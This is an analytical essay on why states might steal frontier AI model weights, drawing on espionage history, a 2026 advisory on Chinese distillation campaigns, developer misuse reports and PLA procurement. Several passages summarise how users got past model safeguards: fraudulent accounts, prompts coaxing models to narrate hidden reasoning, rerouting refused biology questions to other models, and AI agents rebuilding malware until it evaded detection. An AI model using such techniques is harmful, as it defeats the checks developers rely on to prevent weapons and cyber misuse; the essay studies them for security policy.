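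Modern weapons may be harder still to copy. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that these weapons have become so complex that plans and stolen data no longer save an imitator much of the work. China's long struggle to build good fighter engines supports their view, though China has fielded stealth aircraft.

However, a state's overall level of technology is a poor guide to what it will steal. The Soviet Union of the 1940s had excellent physicists but no bomb, so it stole a bomb design. By the late 1970s it had thousands of warheads and mostly sought electronics. China had warheads but wanted smaller ones. Each state stole to fill a gap that mattered to it, and only some of those gaps were in CBRN weapons.

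Model weights should be easier to absorb than a chip or a jet engine because a thief can use them at once, though a shortage of chips would limit that use, much as poor factories limited the Soviet Union. East German industry did less research of its own as it received more stolen information, and a state that used stolen models could become similarly dependent on further thefts.

A state also has to be able to trust the technology it steals. After the Farewell leak, the CIA fed doctored goods into the Soviet collection system, including faulty computer chips and flawed turbines for a gas pipeline. A state with stolen weights could compare the model's answers with those of the public version, but it couldn't do this for a model the developer hadn't released.

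### One theft for every ministry

Named ministries made each Soviet request for technology, so anyone with the files can see who wanted what. The same stolen AI model could help hackers, aircraft designers and a weapons laboratory, so we could infer almost nothing about motive from the number of such thefts.

Computers are the closest precedent. In the mid-1970s the Soviet ministry that built mainframes asked for technical documents on the IBM 370, and the KGB was assigned to get them. Soviet engineers based their own Ryad series on IBM's designs, and the Pentagon paper describes the request as serving military research in general. The United States had barred sales of its most powerful computers to communist countries in 1974. Weiss, who ran the study behind that decision, explains that such machines were useful for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. The American rule therefore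 reflected the uses Washington feared most, but the ministry that requested the documents wanted to build computers, though Soviet warhead designers may well have been waiting for those computers too. Similarly, the concerns behind CBRN thresholds for AI models could differ from a thief's reasons for stealing the models.

A theft was also more attractive when several ministries wanted the same technology. Three ministries jointly requested the cruise missile memory, and the Pentagon paper gives the joint benefit as one reason for its very high priority. Nearly every ministry could join a request for an AI model. Suppose that 12 ministries would each gain 10 points from a model, and that the theft goes ahead if the total gain exceeds 60. The total is 120, or 110 without the nuclear ministry, so the theft goes ahead either way. Help with nuclear weapons would change the decision only if the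 other 11 ministries together gained less than 60. But the nuclear ministry would still get a copy, even if nobody considered its needs when approving the theft.

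## What has been taken from AI companies so far

Soviet ministries put their orders for stolen technology in writing. No comparable document about AI has become public, but in September 2026 three US security agencies listed the abilities they believe Chinese companies have copied from American models. Most are useful for coding, reasoning and office work, and none is specific to CBRN weapons. This is some evidence that states want AI for its general strategic value, but companies did the copying, and their government may want something else.

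### What six Chinese companies copied

In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse six companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, and that this copying is at the core of how the companies develop AI.

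The table is based on the agencies' entry for each company. The abilities listed for Z.AI come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and some of those listed for Moonshot AI come from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Agentic functions let a model carry out a multi-step task by itself, often using other software.

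| Company | When | Models copied | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, agentic functions, legal work, question answering, creative and occupational writing |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics, agentic reasoning, data analysis, computer vision |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
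| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Coding, agentic functions |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

A company that sells a chatbot and a coding assistant needs almost everything on these lists. Nothing on them is specific to conventional weapons or hacking, although a model that writes software well is usually better at finding flaws in it. So the lists fit commercial motives best, and the military and cyber parts of general strategic value less well.

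American developers had made similar accusations in February. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's account, in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made more than 13 million of these and targeted Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade its own models' answers. Anthropic also saw DeepSeek ask Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. This is the only target in these disclosures with an obvious link to the Chinese state, and companies must comply with that censorship to operate in China.

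Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including distillation, biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Only one case involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it was a distillation case. This suggests that people distilling models tried harder than weapons developers to reach the best ones, but Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, not because they were representative. Stronger safeguards on those models may also have discouraged other misuse.

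Parts of the advisory also look careless. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. These include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had already released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The general accusation doesn't depend on these entries, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each reported distillation separately, but any single line of the advisory is weak evidence.

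### What distillation leaves out

Weapons are absent from the lists partly because of how the companies copied the models. American models refuse many questions about making biological or chemical weapons, so a company that sent thousands of these questions would probably lose its accounts and get little to train on. Even a company that badly wanted help with weapons might therefore not have asked for it.

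The companies did try to get around another restriction, the hiding of a model's reasoning. Developers often hide the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, partly because a rival could train on it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts in which the companies asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Neither the agencies' lists nor the February disclosures describe a similar effort to get past safeguards on weapons. This is some evidence that the companies wanted reasoning more than help with weapons, but it isn't strong, because hidden reasoning may be easier to extract and asking for it is less likely to alarm the developer.

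A weapons laboratory could also use better reasoning and mathematics, especially if it has its own test data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, warns that distillation can copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.2 block fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the American models used for comparison. This does not show that Z.AI intended to help anyone build weapons, since adding safeguards takes work that a developer may simply not do. But a Chinese weapons program could benefit from copied reasoning even if no one had copied any answers about weapons.

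### Whether the companies acted for the state

The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination, and CyberScoop says political leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. Mahmood went further in testimony to a House committee in April, describing an "illicit, state-backed campaign" that often has the support of the Chinese Communist Party.

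Much of the reported behaviour looks like that of businesses trying to save money, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams of developers, and choosing routes to the models partly by price. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. It also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. An intelligence service with the $10 million budget of a standard SL4 operation would have less reason to save money on subscriptions.

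The most serious weakness in using the lists as evidence about governments is that the companies would probably have copied coding and reasoning whatever their government wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing no weapons on the lists was 99% if Beijing mainly wanted general strategic value and 90% if it mainly wanted weapons uplift. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should then raise the probability of general strategic value from 50% to only 52%.

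Some of the copying has a direct military connection. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. If so, the group closest to China's nuclear forces used distillation for an ordinary software task. Researchers at a state-owned defence electronics company have worked on detecting malware and tracing cyberattacks.

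These papers tell us more about state motives than the companies' lists do, and they suggest an interest in software, cyber operations and surveillance. But several of Cheung's footnotes cite papers on other subjects, so some of the article's claims are hard to check. Work on nuclear or biological weapons is also unlikely to appear in an open journal, so its absence there is weak evidence that states aren't interested in it.

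### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the agencies published them, the state newspaper Global Times reported (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that Washington applies a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

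The reply disputes whether the copying was wrong more than whether it happened. The complaint about evidence has some merit, since the advisory describes the methods in detail but doesn't include the records behind its account. No court has tested the accusations either. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gave them a clear claim.

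If the ministry is right that distillation is ordinary competition, the campaigns are even weaker evidence of why a government would steal weights. Some American officials present the campaigns as part of a national effort, which, if true, would make the lists good evidence of what Beijing wants.

### How much the copying contributed

It is also unclear how much the companies gained. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit of a distillation campaign, and that it probably varies with the ability copied and how well the company can use the data. Cheung concludes that the distillation of Western models is important to Chinese AI but not decisive. The agencies make a much stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

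The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported could have had a large effect if the answers were good, even though ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Companies use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, which need far less data. In its report on R1, DeepSeek describes fine-tuning at one stage on about 800,000 examples, one-twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported.

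A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to detect copying by questioning the models themselves. According to Cheung, the team used prompts meant to get past a model's trained identity, and got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to call itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to state that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest copying, but a model could also pick up such statements from the large amount of chatbot-written text on the internet, without anyone having distilled another model on purpose.

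The White House also has reason to think the copies are imperfect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of extracting abilities from American models. In his memo, he wrote that the resulting products appear comparable at a fraction of the cost. If the resemblance is partly superficial, China would still gain something from the weights.

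### Engineers who took files

From 2022 to 2023, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that connect thousands of chips to train large models, but they didn't include the weights of a frontier model. A judge overturned Ding's espionage conviction in August 2026.

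Meanwhile, Ding discussed a senior post at one technology company in China, founded another, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. In an application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, he wrote that he wanted to help China match the international level in computing power. Prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit the Chinese state.

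Ding therefore took information about building and running AI computers, which China badly needs. Both a company and the state's AI industry could benefit from it. But the evidence fits Ding wanting to start a rich company and expecting official support, so his choice of files does not show that Beijing told him what to take.

Chinese companies have also sought the chips themselves. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. The aim was apparently to train better models, as with Ding's files. Chips are useful for almost any AI work, so the smuggling doesn't show which use mattered most to the Chinese government.

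### Break-ins

The best-known intrusion at a frontier developer happened at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they didn't announce the breach or tell the FBI. The *New York Times* revealed it in July 2024. The case shows that a developer can keep a break-in private for more than a year, but it provides no evidence about what states want.

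No public case from 2026 shows a nation-state stealing frontier model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to its Mythos model, but using a model without permission is different from copying its weights.

Google reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-type hacking groups it tracks, though it did see attempts to distill its models. It explained that thieves who once had to break into a company can now try to copy some abilities through ordinary paid access. The lack of observed attacks could mean that states had little interest in weights at the time, that distillation already gave them enough, or that they used groups or methods that Google doesn't track.

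A state was probably behind one recent theft of AI technology, though the victims made drones rather than frontier models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, which carried out the SolarWinds operation. The group spied on Ukrainian officials and exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts.

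A Russian intelligence service would have an obvious use for this in the war in Ukraine, which counts here as general strategic value. The theft is better evidence of a state's motive than Ding's files, because the thieves chose military targets, a choice no company's business plan explains. But Anthropic saw the operation only because the group used Claude for it. The theft is also a single case from a war in which drones matter a great deal, and a country at peace might have other priorities.

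### What US officials believe China wants

The US intelligence agencies' 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, quoted by Just Security, judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That aim has economic, military and diplomatic parts. The agencies were describing China's whole approach to AI, not the purpose of any particular theft.

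The NSA's announcement of the September advisory, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, describes the companies' purpose as training their own models. It adds that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it presents the military benefit as a consequence of the copying, not the reason for it. A State Department cable also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of taking American intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

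Chemical and biological weapons come up in this debate mainly as a risk after a model is copied. Just Security warns that if a Chinese company publishes a distilled model with weak safeguards, other states or terrorists might use it to develop such weapons. This is a claim about harm, like the ones behind the developers' own thresholds.

US officials want support for export controls and sanctions, which gives them a reason to say that China is stealing America's lead in AI. Accusing China of copying models to develop biological weapons would help their case even more, so the lack of such a public accusation is slight evidence against the weapons explanation. However, officials might have evidence of this and keep it classified to protect the source.

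### Thefts that would stay secret

The known cases were discovered because of how they were carried out. Distillation leaves millions of requests in the developer's records. Ding copied files from his employer's network while promoting a business that needed them. An intelligence service that copied the weights once and kept quiet might leave neither kind of trace, and a developer that discovered the theft might tell only the government.

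This applies equally to thefts for weapons programs, hacking units and government AI laboratories, since the same spies would probably carry them all out in the same way. Secrecy can therefore support the weapons explanation only if thefts for weapons programs are harder to discover than other state thefts.

Thefts for weapons work may be somewhat harder to discover afterwards than thefts for hacking. A weapons laboratory could run its copy for years on a computer with no outside connection, while a hacking unit has to use the model against someone else's network, where defenders might notice new methods and wonder where they came from.

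## What state-linked users and military buyers want from AI

Distillation campaigns mostly show what companies want. But people who work for governments also use AI models directly, and armed forces publish some of what they want to buy. Both sources mostly show demand for AI for espionage, surveillance, propaganda and conventional weapons. Some state-backed biological research could also support weapons, so we can't conclude that states have no interest in AI for such work.

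### Conventional weapons

Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, a kind of misuse the company had not reported before. In the table, PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

| User | Purpose | How Claude helped | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in northern Yemen | A guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly over 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles | Did the work of software engineers on guidance | No sponsor named |
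| Supplier in China | A system to intercept torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages, and wrote some control software | Probably a defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the navy |
| Researcher in China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Built about 16 modules over 12 versions | Account data and content pointed to research institutions, including the PLA Academy of Military Sciences |
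| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of autonomous attack drones | Wrote and tested the core software | They claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify |
| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Goods with civilian and military uses, some under European trade controls | Found middlemen and drafted tenders and emails | Some orders cited government or defence contracts |
| Defence intelligence writer in China | Reports on foreign directed-energy weapons | Analysed public information and drafted briefings for senior leaders | Methods looked like those of a state service |

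The four teams that worked directly on weapons already had the expertise and hardware, and Claude mainly saved them programming and paperwork. The Yemeni team test-fired its rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon. The Chinese researcher changed the air-defence software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

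All six cases count as general strategic value here. The Yemeni ballistic missile comes closest to counting as weapons uplift, since a missile with that range could carry a nuclear or chemical warhead, but the team wanted help with guidance and the report mentions no such warhead. The cases are good evidence that weapons engineers want a model for its ordinary coding skill, but weaker evidence about what governments want. Only the air-defence case points to a named military institution, and Anthropic concluded that the drone builders were not a Russian state entity.

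### Espionage, surveillance and propaganda

The clearest example of a state user in Anthropic's report is the Russian-speaking group, resembling Midnight Blizzard, that stole the drone vision software. It targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The human operator mostly adjusted these automated routines. In one break-in, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

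Other hacking groups want help finding software flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported significant interest in using AI this way among groups linked to China and North Korea. One North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check that attack code worked. But attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary customers do.

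In February, Google's John Hultquist doubted that the best state hackers would gain much from automation. He told CyberScoop that espionage groups may not want to work faster if speed makes them easier to detect, and that he expected small criminal groups to benefit more. His argument resembles the objection that mature weapons programs gain little from a model because they already have the experts. The Russian operation is evidence against his view, since a skilled espionage group automated much of its work and used AI to stay hidden. By November, the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers in general as moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous AI agents.

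OpenAI has reported further cases of surveillance and propaganda. In October 2025 it banned accounts linked to Chinese government entities, some of which had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). In 2026 it reported that accounts probably from China had tried to influence American debates about AI (OpenAI, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). It also found Russian operatives running a fake research centre as part of a campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

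Microsoft's 2025 report found that state groups using AI concentrated on collecting intelligence and shaping public opinion, according to CRN Asia's *Japan and India seeing highest cybercrime activity in APAC*. In one of the few actual counts, Microsoft found more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, as California Insider's *Microsoft* reported. This kind of count overrepresents propaganda, which has to be published to work, because weapons laboratories keep their calculations secret.

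Some governments want AI to watch their own people. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a religious affairs intelligence unit in China that shrank from many teams of analysts to one office. That office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

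Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work, so heavy use of AI for it doesn't mean that states would steal a model to do it. A state could ask for ten thousand translations and only ten pieces of weapons advice, and still steal a model for the weapons advice.

### Biological research with state support

The Anthropic report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Four involved state funding or a state-linked institution, but Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The company believes it was the first to publish such evidence from its own platform.

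The most worrying case began in May 2026 with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Claude's safeguards blocked all the requests related to the application. These had come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developer responded to the refusals by sending sensitive questions to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same research, so the project had apparently gone beyond a proposal.

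In another case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest models, which Anthropic judged gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis.

Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did much more for a customer applying for a grant to study poxviruses at a state-associated laboratory. It drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The safeguards did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

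The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher, in a state-supported program, used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and design new ones. The declared goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic notes that international compliance assessments for that location raise concerns about the same class of toxins and about the use of AI for biological weapons. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research program and told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports.

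State-linked scientists wanted American models for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, and some kept looking for help after a refusal. These cases are evidence that states seek this kind of help. The venom case is particularly relevant to motive because outside assessors already suspected weapons work in the same field and place.

However, all five projects could have had medical or defensive purposes. Anthropic states that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not assert that they intended harm. According to The Next Web, Klein said of the military institute that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Using false identities is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic doesn't serve the countries where most of this work took place, so a scientist there has to hide their location to use its models, whatever they study. Sending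 refused questions to another model is a little more suspicious, but a vaccine researcher might do the same.

A scientist's good intentions don't establish what a program is for, because a state could use the results of honest research in a weapons program without telling the scientist who put the questions to the AI. Anthropic cites the precedent of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

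Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. This sample is a better guide to proportions than the five cases because Anthropic didn't pick the most striking examples. It suggests that most of the scientific demand from these institutions is unrelated to weapons. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts had notable potential for misuse, and it could include only activity it had linked to such an institution.

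The company took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence of imminent biological threats aided by Claude. This evidence makes a weapons motive more plausible for some states, but it doesn't show that the motive is strong enough to prompt a theft.

### What the Chinese military buys

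Purchasing records come from the armed forces themselves, so attribution is less of a problem. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to help commanders make decisions and choose targets, tools to predict unrest and political tension, facial recognition, deepfakes and cyber tools. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American space systems.

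Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by purpose because they thought the counts could mislead, since some requests gave too little detail and others covered several tasks. They also largely left out requests about robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites. Their list therefore shows that the PLA wants AI for many purposes, but not how it ranks them.

The documents are also unlikely to show CBRN work. They are unclassified, and the PLA published them to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Most were for small projects lasting three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. A nuclear weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to advertise its problems to new suppliers, so the lack of such requests is almost no evidence that the PLA doesn't want AI for CBRN work. CSET's earlier study *Harnessed Lightning*, which analysed 343 AI contracts from a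 sample of more than 66,000 procurement records, noted that the PLA prefers to keep its actual technical capabilities secret.

The records do show that the PLA can buy a lot of AI at home. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Only 338 of them won more than one contract.

Some PLA units ask for Chinese language models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack" and propaganda, or work with a cyber training system that could carry out automated attacks. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek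 Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In a story published in BusinessWorld, Reuters reported finding a dozen such tenders but said it could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen.

At least one of these requests was for modest equipment. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 35 of these chips, so the laboratory could not have run a stolen frontier model of that size on 16. The PLA could run one centrally, but laboratories that plan around small models do not yet need stolen weights.

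### Why users are a poor guide to thieves

The numbers of weapons and biology cases are not directly comparable, because Anthropic chose both kinds for being notable and its ability to detect each kind of misuse differs. It has long had safeguards for detecting dangerous biology, which flagged the grant application, but only recently introduced ones designed to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives. Biology could therefore be overrepresented among the published cases, even though many biological weapons questions may never reach Claude.

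As with distillation, refusals may deter users from asking some questions, which would then be missing from the records. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance malware. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Refusals probably deter CBRN questions the most, because developers guard against those most heavily. If so, the records would understate demand for weapons help more than demand for anything else.

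A developer also sees only part of what its users do. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, told Axios that investigators get "just a glimpse" when someone works with several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that people may use different models at different points in an operation. A weapons program could do its harmless coding with Claude and save the revealing questions for a model on its own computers.

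More importantly, most of these users, such as a virologist who wants help with a grant application, have no say in what their government steals. The Russian espionage group is the main exception. If it is Midnight Blizzard, it belongs to an intelligence service that could plausibly try to steal model weights, and it has already used AI for espionage and stolen drone technology. Its activity is therefore the best single indication of what a capable thief wants, and it points to general strategic value. But the group's superiors could give it different orders when a weapons laboratory needs something.

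All of these people also had some access already. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes professional services that supply anonymous access to premium models, and Microsoft (2026) reports that attackers steal AI serving capacity, which lets them run models at someone else's expense. While such access is cheap and bans last only days, a user has little reason to ask a spy agency for the weights. Strong demand for a model through accounts could even mean that stealing its weights is unnecessary.

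### When blocked access makes weights more attractive

Better safeguards could make accounts a poorer alternative to theft. The incentive to steal model weights could become particularly strong for biology. Anthropic concluded from its cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. Such programs would probably exclude a military institute in a country the company doesn't serve.

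So far, blocked users have found easier options than stealing weights. The platform for virologists switched to a more permissive model, and the bird flu researcher settled for a weaker one. The Yemeni team had already built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude.

Suppose a frontier model without safeguards is worth 100 points to a weapons laboratory, disguised access to it is worth 90, and the best open-weight model is worth 70 (these numbers are invented). Stealing the weights then adds 10 points. If the developer blocks all disguised access, theft adds 30. This triples the motive, but it is still much smaller than the 100 points the laboratory would gain if it had no other model.

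The same pressure applies outside CBRN weapons, since developers also restrict help with hacking and conventional weapons. But conventional weapons work is easier to disguise than a request for help making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic found procurement for weapons programs hard to detect because each request for a price or a supplier looked ordinary. Better safeguards could therefore strengthen the weapons motive more than most of the others, which is a point in favour of the weapons account.

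Monitoring could matter even more than refusals. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets with defensive value when they use its models, and it shares some of its findings with governments. Any security service that reads this has a good reason to keep its weapons scientists off American AI services. The most serious weapons programs would then be missing from the company's records and would have the most need for a private copy of the model.

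A private copy doesn't have to be stolen, however. The Chinese researcher who built the air-defence software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the finished Malian surveillance platform uses local models. Most of the PLA chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were also for equipment on the military's own premises. A weapons laboratory, a hacking unit or a missile designer on a closed network would need stolen weights only for work that open-weight models can't do well enough.

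## Which capabilities should trigger protection against state theft

A developer can decide when to protect a model against state theft without knowing why a state would want it. A rule that requires protection once a model can help with CBRN weapons could be a good one even if no government ever steals a model for that help, because a stolen model keeps all its abilities, including those the thief didn't care about. But the rule could apply too late if states want models well before they can help with these weapons, or if the protection takes years to build.

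### Harm from a theft with another motive

A theft does harm only if someone then uses the model for something catastrophic, so it helps to split the harm in the earlier formula into two parts:

*E* = *p* × *u* × *d*

where *p* is still the yearly chance of theft, *u* is how much the theft raises the chance of a catastrophic use, and *d* is the damage from that use. If a model has several dangerous uses, *E* is *p* times the sum of *u* × *d* over all of them.

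In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a state steals models only to speed up its own AI research, and has a 10% chance of success each year. Its first target can't help with weapons but could help with an attack on a power grid. Stealing that model raises the chance of such an attack by two percentage points, and the attack would do 100 points of damage, so a theft does 2 points of expected harm. The developer's next model is equally good at research but can also help make biological weapons. If there is a 5% chance that someone in the thief's government eventually uses that help, and the damage would be 2,000 points, a theft does another 100 points of expected harm. Security against state theft costs 5 points a year and cuts the annual chance of theft to 2%.

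| Model and thief | Expected harm per theft | Expected harm per year without the security | Harm the security prevents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help with weapons | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Help with weapons; thief has no mature program | 102 | 10.2 | 8.16 |
| Help with weapons; thief has a mature program | 4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Help with weapons; thief has a mature program; 50% chance that the copy spreads | 104 | 10.4 | 8.32 |

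If the thief has no mature weapons program, security can be worth its cost for a model that provides weapons uplift but not for one that doesn't, even when the thief's motive and chance of success are the same for both. A weapons threshold can therefore be right even when weapons uplift is not the motive for the theft.

The states best able to steal a model mostly have mature weapons programs, which weakens the argument from harm just as it weakened the weapons account. Such a state could already have done most of the damage without the model, so the added chance of weapons use in the table is 0.1% instead of 5%. The harm prevented is then worth much less than the security costs.

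The argument holds again if the stolen weights are likely enough to spread. If there is a 50% chance that they reach other groups, and a 10% chance that one of those groups then uses them for a weapon, the expected harm from a theft exceeds 100 points. With the other numbers unchanged, the security is worthwhile once the chance of spreading exceeds about 29%.

Stolen secrets sometimes spread. The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands ended up in Libya. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. But model weights are much bulkier than hacking tools, and a state that stole a model to get ahead has a good reason not to share it. So 50% is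 probably too high an estimate of the chance that weights spread after a single theft, though the chance grows with every agency that receives a copy. A leaked copy also becomes less dangerous as open-weight models catch up.

For thieves like China and Russia, then, the case for a CBRN threshold is mostly that they might lose control of what they stole.

### When a weapons trigger fails

A trigger based on weapons capability can be well timed only if strategic value emerges at the same time. The table shows how each combination of the two affects the trigger, with an example.

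| | Low strategic value | High strategic value |
|---|---|---|
| **No weapons capability** | Works: the trigger doesn't fire, and the model doesn't need state-level security. Example: GPT-3.5, which free models surpassed long ago | Fires too late. Example: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| **Weapons capability** | Often fires needlessly. Example: a small private model trained on the genomes of human viruses | Works, if the model's predecessors were not already worth stealing. Example: a future model that can replace both weapons specialists and AI researchers |

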